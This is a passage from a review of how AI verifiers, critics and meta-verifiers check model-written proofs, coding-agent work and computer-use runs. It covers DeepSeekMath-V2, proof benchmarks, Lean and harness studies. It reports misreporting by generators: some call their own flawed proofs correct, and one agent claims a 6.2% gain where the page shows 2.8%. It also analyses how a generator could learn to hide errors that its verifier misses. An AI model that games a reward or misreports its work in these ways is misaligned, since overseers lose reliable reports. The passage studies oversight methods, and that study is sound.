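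The last row shows a limit of meta-verification, which improves the precision of critiques but does not directly improve their recall. The meta-verifier is instructed to judge only the defects that an analysis reports, so an analysis that reports none gets full marks for its reasons even if the proof is obviously wrong. Only the score reward penalises missed errors, and only when missing them changes the score. A verifier that reports only one of a proof's three fatal errors can still earn the full reward.

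### Better reasons behind the same scores

Adding meta-verification raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. Comparing the two verifiers by their scores alone would therefore have missed the improvement. The change would help a developer who sends the critiques back to a generator, because they would contain fewer false complaints, but not one who uses only the verdicts.

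The meta-verifier supplied both these quality ratings and the training reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. Shao and colleagues didn't report expert ratings from before and after this training, or test whether the better analyses led to better revisions.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used expert annotations in *AdvancedMathBench* to measure how often current models reject a proof for bad reasons. Their 888 model-written proofs cover undergraduate and doctoral mathematics. The experts annotated each proof in full instead of stopping at the first error, because a trivial slip may come before the fatal error. A model then compared each verifier's analysis with the experts' notes, and its judgments agreed with those of human assessors 96.7% of the time.

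| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with reasons that failed the comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, its reasons nearly always passed. Requiring sound reasons lowered balanced F1 by an average of 9.0 points across all eleven verifiers, and no verifier scored above 65.1. These proofs are harder to judge than a random sample because Kong and colleagues chose ones on which another model's repeated checks had disagreed.

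They also trained two versions of a verifier and tested both on 94 other proofs. The version rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs. The version also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1% and accepted about the same share of valid proofs. The test is small, but it suggests that rewarding good reasons can also improve verdicts, an improvement DeepSeek did not see.

Other checkers from 2026 mostly report verdicts or grades. *ProofVerifier* (2026), for example, describes a trained checker that reached 82.4% accuracy on its own test set, averaged over eight runs. Grades are hard to evaluate because experts differ. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to olympiad problems and had two experts grade them from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point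 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

Ospanov and colleagues improved the models' grades with a method that resembles meta-verification. A model writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades. The same model then repeatedly rates how fair the justifications are, checking the promising ones more often. Both methods rely on the idea that judging a stated reason is easier than finding one.

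### Rewarding the generator for admitting flaws

DeepSeek next used the verifier to train a proof generator. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a generator asked to write and evaluate a proof in one response tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the generator for both the proof and an honest evaluation of it:

*reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (score reward × meta-verification score)*

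The verifier supplies the proof score. The score reward now measures how close the generator's score for its own proof is to the verifier's, and the meta-verification score rates the flaws the generator reports in that proof.

| Verifier's view of the proof | Generator's evaluation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No flaws, score 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Identifies them, score 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
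| Minor errors | No flaws, score 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| Fatal error | Identifies it, score 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Fatal error | No flaws, score 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't fix a fatal error gets a higher reward for reporting it than for hiding it. If it reduces the fatal error to a minor one and reports that honestly, its reward rises from 0.24 to 0.62, so the reward strongly favors repairing the errors it finds before answering.

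The reward favors admitting a flaw only when the verifier also detects it. If the verifier misses a fatal error and scores the proof 1, a generator that calls the proof correct receives a reward of 1.00, but one that reports the error and scores its own proof 0 receives only 0.76. Errors that the verifier can't detect could therefore become more common during training, and the generator would learn not to report them.

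### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Having experts label them all would have been slow, so Shao and colleagues automated the work:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses it several times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the assessments confirm it.
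3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes the label.
4. If none of the reported flaws survives, the label is 1. In all other cases, the proof goes to an expert or is dropped.

For example, suppose five of eight analyses accept a proof, one scores it 0.5 and two score it 0, and the procedure requires two valid analyses. If the meta-verifier confirms both analyses that scored it 0, the label is 0, even though most analyses accepted the proof. If it confirms only one of them, the proof gets no automatic label. If it rejects all three analyses that found fault, the label is 1.

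This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figures. A label of 1 is the least certain, because it means only that no analysis found a flaw that the meta-verifier confirmed.

### Searching with 64 proofs and 64 analyses

For contest problems, the finished model used its critiques to revise proofs. It first wrote 64 proofs of a problem and analysed each one 64 times, or 4,096 analyses in all. In each round, it took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported flaws. It wrote one revision for each pair, producing 512 new proofs. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. If every new proof also received 64 analyses, a search that ran all 16 rounds would need more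 than half a million analyses.

Mathematicians graded DeepSeekMath-V2's best proofs. The model reached gold-medal level at both the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where it solved five of six problems, and the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. These were leading results for 2025, although the training data may have included solutions to the two 2024 contests.

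The fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. This is good evidence that its judgments were useful, though it comes from only 24 problems. The results don't show how much the written criticism contributed, because Shao and colleagues ran no search in which the generator received only scores or started from scratch with the same amount of computation.

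### Why 64 checks are not 64 independent checks

Suppose one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw. If 64 analyses are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. A majority vote would almost certainly miss the flaw, since only about three of the 64 analyses would report it and the rest would accept the proof.

The 64 analyses are probably not independent, because the same model writes them all from the same instructions. It may sometimes catch a missing case but never catch a theorem that it recalls incorrectly. Suppose half of all flaws have a 10% chance of detection in each analysis and the other half have no chance. The average is still 5%, but 64 analyses would find nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of all flaws. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI-assisted research in economic theory, warns about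 this problem, in which the model that proposes a lemma and the model that checks it share a mistake.

False alarms also accumulate. If each analysis has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, there is a 47% chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses will reject it. At 5%, that chance rises to 96%. Checking the criticisms can prevent many of these false rejections. Suppose each analysis has a 5% chance of raising a false complaint about a correct proof and a 5% chance of finding the flaw in an incorrect one. If the meta-verifier dismisses nine in ten false complaints and confirms nine in ten true ones, the chance of rejecting a correct proof falls from 96% to 27%, while the chance of catching a flaw falls only from 96% to 95%.

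The final checker in *AdvancedMathBench* runs eight times and accepts a proof only if every run does. Without this rule, it rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 81.4% of valid ones. Eight independent checks with those rates would reject nearly every invalid proof and accept only 19% of the valid ones. The checker actually rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of valid ones, so its runs were far from independent and mostly made the same judgments.

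Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared majority voting with rejecting a proof as soon as any check finds an error. Voting barely helped. Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, so later checks focus on different passages. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, this method raised the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

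Some of those rejections were correct. Huang and colleagues sampled cases where a model had rejected a proof that the benchmark labelled correct, and read the model's criticisms.

| Verifier | Critical error that the label missed | Minor error | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The reviewers were assessing their own method, but the contrast between strong and weak verifiers is large. Without the written reasons, they couldn't have told Qwen's 18 baseless rejections from the real errors GPT-5 found. Rejecting a proof after any complaint is therefore sensible with a strong verifier but risky with a weak one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models, but up to about 25% less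 consistent when they judged the same proof again.

### What Lean can and cannot check

The proof checker Lean avoids most of these problems. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms, so a single acceptance is enough and nobody has to judge a critique.

That guarantee covers only the statement as written. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that for every number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*. If the Lean translation replaces "every" with "some", it can be proved by noting that 2 is a prime larger than 1. Lean would rightly accept that proof, although it doesn't show that there are infinitely many primes. Someone still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, but that is usually much less to read than the proof.

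A rejection by Lean is harder to interpret than an acceptance. The mathematical idea may be wrong, or the proof may skip a detail or use an outdated name, as in the 50 proofs with obsolete syntax in Li and Li's experiment. Lean's error message shows where the formal proof fails, but not whether the underlying idea can be repaired. An informal critic can address that question directly, though its answer may be wrong.

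Formal checking also takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed, on average, hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens to solve one Putnam problem in formal language. DeepSeekMath-V2's searches were computationally heavy too. Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. A developer can use written criticism to develop an argument, then use Lean to check whether the formal version is correct.

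## Separate reviewers for coding agents

A coding agent can check its code by running it. The *agent harness* is the software that gives the model its tools, returns their results and determines when the work is finished. A simple harness accepts the work as soon as the model stops calling tools. To add another check, a developer can have the harness send the agent back to work or have a second model test the result and report what it finds.

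*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 such designs on seven coding models, using about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks and running each task three times per model. Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, such as setting up a web server, and SWE-bench Verified contains reported problems to fix in real software projects. With no added checks, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table gives the range of average gains, in percentage points, for the designs in each of four layers.

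| Layer | What the harness does | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | Tells the agent at the start to run its work and fix any faults | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 |
| Reminders | Repeats this advice after edits | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 |
| Completion gates | Sends the agent back to work when it tries to finish | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 |
| Independent review | Has a separate critic test the work and return findings | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 |

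Zhang and colleagues chose tasks of varying difficulty, partly based on how often models solved them, so the gains on the full benchmarks could differ.

### A rejection with no check behind it

Some completion gates prompt the agent to inspect or run its work. Three others always reject the agent's first attempt to finish, without checking the work. The harness sends the message "An automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete", orders the agent to keep working, and accepts whatever the agent delivers next. One version also sends the message if the agent is still working after 80% of the time limit.

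Such a gate has *d* and *f* both equal to 1 in the one-round formula. If the agents' work at that point was correct as often as it was without a gate, about 55% of the rejections on Terminal-Bench and 71% on SWE-bench were false alarms.

The critic, by contrast, checks the work. It is always Qwen3.7-Plus, and it receives the task and either the agent's changes or a record of the whole session. It lists the requirements, tests each one on the agent's files without altering them, and returns a verdict with evidence and advice on closing any gaps. If the critic approves, the work is finished; otherwise, the agent revises once and the harness accepts the result without another review.

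| Design | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection, labelled as automated | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Rejection, sent as a user's message | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| The same, also sent when time runs short | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Critic sees the changes and tests the agent's claims | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Critic sees the changes and works from the task alone | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Critic sees the session and tests the agent's claims | 8.4 | 6.1 |
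| Critic sees the session and works from the task alone | 9.5 | 3.9 |

On Terminal-Bench, critics raised scores by an average of 7.7 points across designs, and rejection gates by 4.0. On SWE-bench, the averages were almost equal, at 5.4 and 5.2. The best single designs of each kind gained 6.6 and 6.2 points there, a difference far too small to matter with so few tasks.

One model accounts for much of the critics' success on SWE-bench. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points from the four critics but only 3.4 from the best rejection gate. Across the other six models, that gate added an average of 6.7 points, while the best critic added 4.8.

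The critics' clearest advantage is cost. On Terminal-Bench, total cost was 1.60 to 1.76 times the baseline with rejection gates and 1.13 to 1.25 times with critics. On SWE-bench, it was 1.48 to 1.56 times with gates and 1.00 to 1.04 times with critics. The critic figures include the reviews and revisions.

After a rejection from the "user" on Terminal-Bench, agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps, depending on the model, and changed files in 86 to 96% of the runs. Some of those edits must have changed solutions that were already correct. A critic can approve a correct solution and spare the agent this work. The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, is also cheaper, at $1.19 per million output tokens compared with $5.37 for Qwen3.7-Max, one of the coding models. Much of the saving therefore probably comes from the critic's verdicts and low price, and would remain if the critic gave no reasons.

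### One bug, fixed with and without a finding

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to write a regular expression (a search pattern) that extracts dates from log lines containing an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that worked only when the date came after the address. It found the date in `192.168.1.1 2023-05-15` but missed it in `2023-05-15 192.168.1.1`. In the run without added checks, the pattern passed the agent's own 39 tests and then failed the official grader.

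In another run, a gate rejected the work without giving a reason. The agent ran 26 more tests, all of which passed, and then tried a line with the date first. When the pattern matched nothing, the agent reread the task, removed the assumption about order, and passed.

In a third run, a critic tried the pattern on `logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1`. It reported that the pattern had missed the date because the date came before the address. The agent's first revision still failed on that line, and the agent needed several more attempts to produce one that passed.

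These are single runs, so they can't show which method fixes this bug more often. But they show that a rejection alone can be enough when the agent can find the failing case itself, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did in Yen and colleagues' coding experiments.

Other bugs are harder for the agent to find. Qwen3.7-Max translated a COBOL program into Python and confirmed that the two programs agreed on several valid and invalid transactions. The critic tried a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The COBOL program dropped the minus sign because its field had no room for one, but the Python program kept it and made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the mismatch, fixed the format and passed. Without a critic, the same model stopped after its own comparisons and failed.

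Extra checking can also do damage. A gate prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck a working web deployment by using it as a real user would. The agent saved new text to the branches it was supposed to deliver, and it failed the task because it left the text there.

### More rounds and more critics

Zhang and colleagues also tried several rounds of review and several critics on Terminal-Bench, using the design in which the critic sees the changes and tests the agent's claims.

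| Review | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

In each new round, the critic receives its previous checklist, retests the items that failed and checks whether the revision broke anything. When several critics review the same work, they don't see each other's findings. If any of them objects, the coding agent receives all the objections together and revises once.

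Using four critics was almost as accurate as using four rounds of review and cost 19% less. The reviews cost about $0.14 per run in both cases, but the agent revised more with repeated rounds. Most of the benefit of extra rounds came from the second round, though its effect varied widely by model. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%. Like DeepSeekMath-V2's repeated analyses, the critics all come from one model, so they miss the same kinds of defects.

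### What else differs between a gate and a critic

The critic differs from a gate in more than its findings. It is usually a different model from the agent, and it starts with a fresh context, runs new tests, and gives a verdict that depends on the work. To isolate the effect of the findings, a harness could run the critic as usual but tell the agent only that the critic rejected the work, as Chang and colleagues did with grammar corrections. None of the 17 designs does this.

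Using a different model as the reviewer may matter little by itself. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 did not find significantly more of them than Opus did in a fresh session, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Opus. But different models found partly different errors. One review by Opus and one by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage could come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models.

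A fresh context may help, but the evidence is also mixed. On the same material, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that a review in a fresh session was better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review there. Song left out one run with unverifiable records, and including it would have made the advantage over a single review significant too.

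Some of the gain attributed to a critic may come simply from a second chance to work on the task. Qwen3.7-Max gained 15.5 points on Terminal-Bench when a gate prompted it to recheck its work by running it. Its gains from the four critics ranged from 10.7 to 19.0 points.

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of model and harness on 129 tasks rebuilt from real users' sessions. In one condition, each agent revised its first solution after receiving only the original request again. In the other, it received a list of defects and instructions for fixing them, based on a rubric. The average score rose by 4.3 points with the repeated request and by 10.1 points with the feedback, and feedback did better in all 19 combinations. Revising without any explanation therefore produced about two fifths of the gain seen with feedback.

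In one of these tasks, GLM-5.2 had to add a login service to an existing application. On its first attempt, it wrote the code but finished without running it because the tools for compiling it were missing. The feedback listed specific defects and required a service that compiled and answered login requests. The agent then installed the tools, used the compiler's messages to fix further errors, and delivered a working service. Giving the agent a test to pass probably helped as much as explaining the defects.

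The rubric that shaped the feedback was also used to score the revisions, so some of the extra gain could come from telling the agents the grading criteria. The automated grader's exact scores also agreed only weakly with human reference scores after correction for chance, although it usually agreed with people on whether a solution was usable.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) tested a loop in which an external check accepted or rejected each of an agent's changes. The share of wasted attempts changed little (0.50 against 0.56) when the check's messages left out the numerical results and gave only the verdict. This suggests that a verdict based on a real measurement can provide most of the check's benefit, but the verdict-only version had just three runs on one task.

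A separate reviewer can still be too lenient. Anthropic's 2026 account of its work on long-running agents describes an evaluator that clicks through a finished application and reports bugs to the agent that built it. Early versions found real problems but classed them as minor and approved the work. A developer had to read the evaluator's logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgments were reasonable. When Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for some tasks that the new model could do reliably on its own, but it still helped on harder ones.

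The critics also did well on work that people judged by eye. Zhang and colleagues had raters do blind comparisons of games, charts and other visual products made with and without added checks. Averaged across models, the four critic designs won more comparisons than they lost, by margins of 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points. However, Qwen3.8-Max benefited far more than any other model, and without it the average margins fall to between 3.6 and 12.7 points. The test didn't include a rejection gate, so it can't separate the effect of the critics' findings from the effect of doing more work.

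### How well agents check themselves

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* helps explain why telling an agent to check its work has limited value. Ten models attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench in a harness that didn't tell them to test anything, but after producing a complete solution, they checked it 99.53% of the time.

To find out whether these checks gave the right result, the researchers needed to know if each solution was correct at the moment the agent checked it. They proceeded in three steps:

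1. Language models read the record of a run, located the first complete solution and noted whether the agent's next check exposed an error.
2. A program repeated the agent's actions in a fresh environment up to that solution, and the official grader scored it.
3. The researchers compared this score with the result of the agent's check and with the score of the final solution.

In one run, for example, GLM-5.2 completed a formal proof that addition gives the same result in either order. The grader rejected this version. The agent's own check, an attempt to compile the proof, also failed and showed the faulty line. The agent fixed the line and the final proof passed, so the run counts as one detected error and one successful repair.

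When a check exposed an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. Passing a check was much weaker evidence, because only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The agents detected about 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired only about half of those. The other repairs failed even though the agent had usually seen specific evidence, such as a compiler error or wrong output.

On 20 runs with human-corrected labels, the three labelling models got every part of the label right in 77 to 87% of cases. The differences between agents are still much larger than labelling errors are likely to explain.

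| Agent | First solution correct | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 25.4% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of ten agents | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

The small Qwen3.5-9B scores higher than GPT-5.5 on error detection, probably because the two models make different mistakes. A weak model often writes programs that crash on the first run, while the errors left in a strong model's work are harder to detect. GPT-5.5 is much better at repairing the errors it does detect.

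Across the ten agents, repair rate and final accuracy were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). This doesn't prove that better repair caused the higher accuracy, because a more capable model will do better at both.

### Why detection and repair need separate scores

Better error detection would help GPT-5.5 much more than Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.5 detects and repairs about 37% of its wrong solutions, and Qwen3.5-9B about 16%. If a critic raised detection to 90% for both, and the newly found errors were as easy to repair as the ones they already detect, GPT-5.5 would repair 68% of its wrong solutions and Qwen3.5-9B 21%. Qwen3.5-9B needs feedback that makes repair easier, or a stronger model to do the repairs.

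An agent can also run out of time to repair a defect. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a critic correctly told GLM-5.2 that cancelled tasks in its program were not finishing their cleanup, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent could fix the problem. The final score counts this review as a failure even though the critic detected the defect.

Zhang and colleagues measured the critics by final accuracy and cost, so their results don't show whether the critics helped mainly by catching more wrong solutions, by leaving correct ones alone, or by making repairs easier. Repeating the agents' actions up to the point of review, as in the self-verification study, would give the critics' detection and repair rates.

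The self-verification study also tested a training method in which a small model worked on a task until it had a complete solution, and a stronger model then checked and repaired it. The small model learned from the stronger model's part of each successful run. This raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved by three small models by 9.7 to 16.9 points. On average, the study's separate measures showed that the models' first solutions were correct 5.5 points more often, and that the net gain from the work that followed grew by another 7.2 points. The method worked better than training on the stronger model's complete runs, probably because it taught the small models to deal with their own kinds of mistake.

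## Checking work that has no answer key

A reviewer can test a coding agent's work by running the program, but can't test the work of many other agents this way. When an agent books a table, builds a financial model or edits a diagram, a verifier usually has to judge the result from files, screenshots and a record of the agent's actions. Researchers can measure such a verifier's accuracy only by comparing its judgments with those of people, who often disagree with each other.

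### Writing a rubric for a web task

Computer-use agents operate websites and programs by clicking and typing. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a system that checks these agents' work. It writes a rubric for the user's request, assigns points to each criterion, and scores the agent's run against the rubric.

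Bad rubrics caused many early errors. One user asked for a live music event on Eventbrite and for songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed, but without those criteria it earned 5 of 6 and passed.

Rosset and colleagues made three other changes to the rubrics:

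- The verifier writes the rubric before it sees what the agent did. When a single model call did both jobs, it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.
- Each mistake costs points only once. One agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice but not for going on to report Timberlake's net worth.
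- Some criteria apply only under a condition. If the user wants the price of a window seat on a direct flight and no direct flight exists, the verifier leaves that criterion out of the total.

The run's score is the number of points earned divided by the number available on the criteria that apply.

### Scoring the run

The evidence for a criterion may appear in only one of several dozen screenshots, so the verifier rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions alone and again with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as putting a product in the cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery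 times. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

The rubric score measures how well the agent worked, and a separate verdict records whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page may earn full points and still fail. A developer can see from the score and verdict together that the problem was access to the site, not the agent's choices.

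To reach a verdict, the verifier has to separate critical failures from nitpicks. Rounding $5.95 to $6 is a nitpick, but buying a warranty that nobody requested is a critical failure. Early versions of the verifier rejected many runs over small matters, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free.

The verifier must identify a specific critical issue before it can fail a run that earned at least 95% of its points. An AI research agent added this rule while trying to improve the human-designed verifier. Rosset and colleagues call it the agent's most effective single change, but the verifier agreed less well with people when it was later rerun with no new changes, so part of the apparent gain was luck.

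### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If two judges agree on 80% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The table compares three verifiers' verdicts with experts' verdicts on 140 runs.

| Verifier and model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | κ |
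|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

Giving the two older verifiers a stronger model made them much stricter but improved overall agreement little or not at all. The Universal Verifier almost never accepted a failed run, but it rejected about a third of the successful runs. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the team tuned its design on the same 140 runs.

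A test with outside annotators is more revealing. They judged 106 other runs, then read the verifier's output and could change their minds.

| Compared with people's verdicts | Before they read the output | After they read it |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Failed runs accepted | 5% | 4% |
| Successful runs rejected | 62% | 35% |

The annotators changed 34 of their individual verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. In one case, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator had trusted the result because the agent had set the right filters, but the verifier pointed out a cheaper car in the same list. The explanation corrected the human label in this case, but in others, annotators may have deferred to the verifier because its explanation sounded confident.

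Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but this holds only for the labels people gave after reading the verifier's output. Before they read it, agreement (κ) was 0.57 between two annotators and 0.39 between the verifier and people.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The Universal Verifier also reports what type of error the agent made and at which step. Rosset and colleagues compared its verdicts and scores, but not these diagnoses, with human labels. Other researchers have tested whether models can locate the cause of a failure in a long record.

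For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Three experts labelled each run's *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

The best method for identifying the responsible agent gave GPT-4o the whole record at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the decisive step presented the record one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 11.6%. On the longest records, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

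The consequences of a mistake can look worse than the mistake itself. In one run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent later steps trying to recover. A method that judges each step separately may identify one of the failed recoveries as the mistake. For revision, placing the mistake too late is worse than placing it too early, because restarting after the mistake preserves it, while restarting too early only repeats some good work.

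Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, address this with a method called SOAP. It gives each step an error score based on a language model's internal activity as the model reads the record. It then raises the scores of earlier steps that suspicious later steps depend on:

*final score = step's own score + γ × weighted average of later steps' scores*

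The weights reflect how much the model attends to the earlier step when it processes each later one, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment.

| Accuracy for the decisive step, without the right answer | Automatically built teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Best method in 2025 | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| ErrorProbe, tested in 2026 with Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

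SOAP beat all eight other methods in this comparison. But its test covered only half of each set, and the 34.5% figure comes from 10 of 29 runs. SOAP also returns only a location, so a developer still has to work out what went wrong.

Other methods also ask a model for a reason. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asks for the critical step and one to three sentences explaining the choice, and *CoLFA* (2026) asks for a step and a brief explanation. The scores rarely test these explanations directly. *BLADE* (2026), for example, counts only whether the method names the right agent and step. *DeFA* (2026) also gives credit for locations within one or three steps of the right one and for naming the right type of failure.

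The labels can also be disputed. According to *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), the step marked in Zhang and colleagues' dataset is often the earliest visible problem rather than the most damaging one. In one run, the marked step was reasonable exploration, but the agents later stalled and a content filter stopped the run.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by starting with successful runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted one error into each run and kept only those that then failed, leaving 12,326 examples. The cause of each failure is known, but the inserted errors can be easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a classifier that read one step at a time found the error in 95 to 100% of runs from two agent systems. On runs from one of those systems, GPT-4.1 found it 58.8% of the time, while always choosing the last step with written reasoning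 found it 99.7% of the time. High accuracy on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can find the cause of a natural failure.

### Errors on each criterion

A rubric written by experts narrows the verifier's job. Dücker and colleagues used 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a valuation model in a spreadsheet, with 2,464 criteria in all. Two bankers judged every criterion, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The bankers' agreement (κ = 0.82) was higher than the 0.57 for whole web tasks, probably in part because a specific criterion leaves less room for interpretation.

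Dücker and colleagues' verifier, Gandalf, is an agent that works on a copy of the finished files. For each criterion, it decides which files to open and which calculations to run, then returns a verdict with its reasons and evidence. The researchers scored only the verdicts. The bankers labeled 831 criteria as unmet and 1,633 as met.

| Model running Gandalf | Unmet criteria accepted | Met criteria rejected | F1 for unmet criteria |
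|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 115 | 111 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 156 | 0.892 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 | 266 | 0.849 |

The F1 scores of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol are not statistically distinguishable, but the two models would give a generator very different feedback. With Gemini, Gandalf would send the generator about 34 complaints per task, five of them false, and miss five unmet criteria. With Sol, it would send about 45 complaints per task, 11 of them false, and miss only one unmet criterion. Like the rubric-aware critiques described earlier, either list would also reveal to the generator how its work is graded.

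A verifier's access to the evidence can matter more than the choice of model. In a second set of tasks, agents managed calendars, messages and bookings. The verifiers Archipelago and Gandalf both used Gemini 3 Flash to check the work. Archipelago, which works from extracted text and changes to files, wrongly rejected about 80 of the 160 criteria that the agents had met. Gandalf wrongly rejected six. It could query the applications themselves, for example to see whether an agent had sent a message.

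### Why false acceptance ends a loop too early

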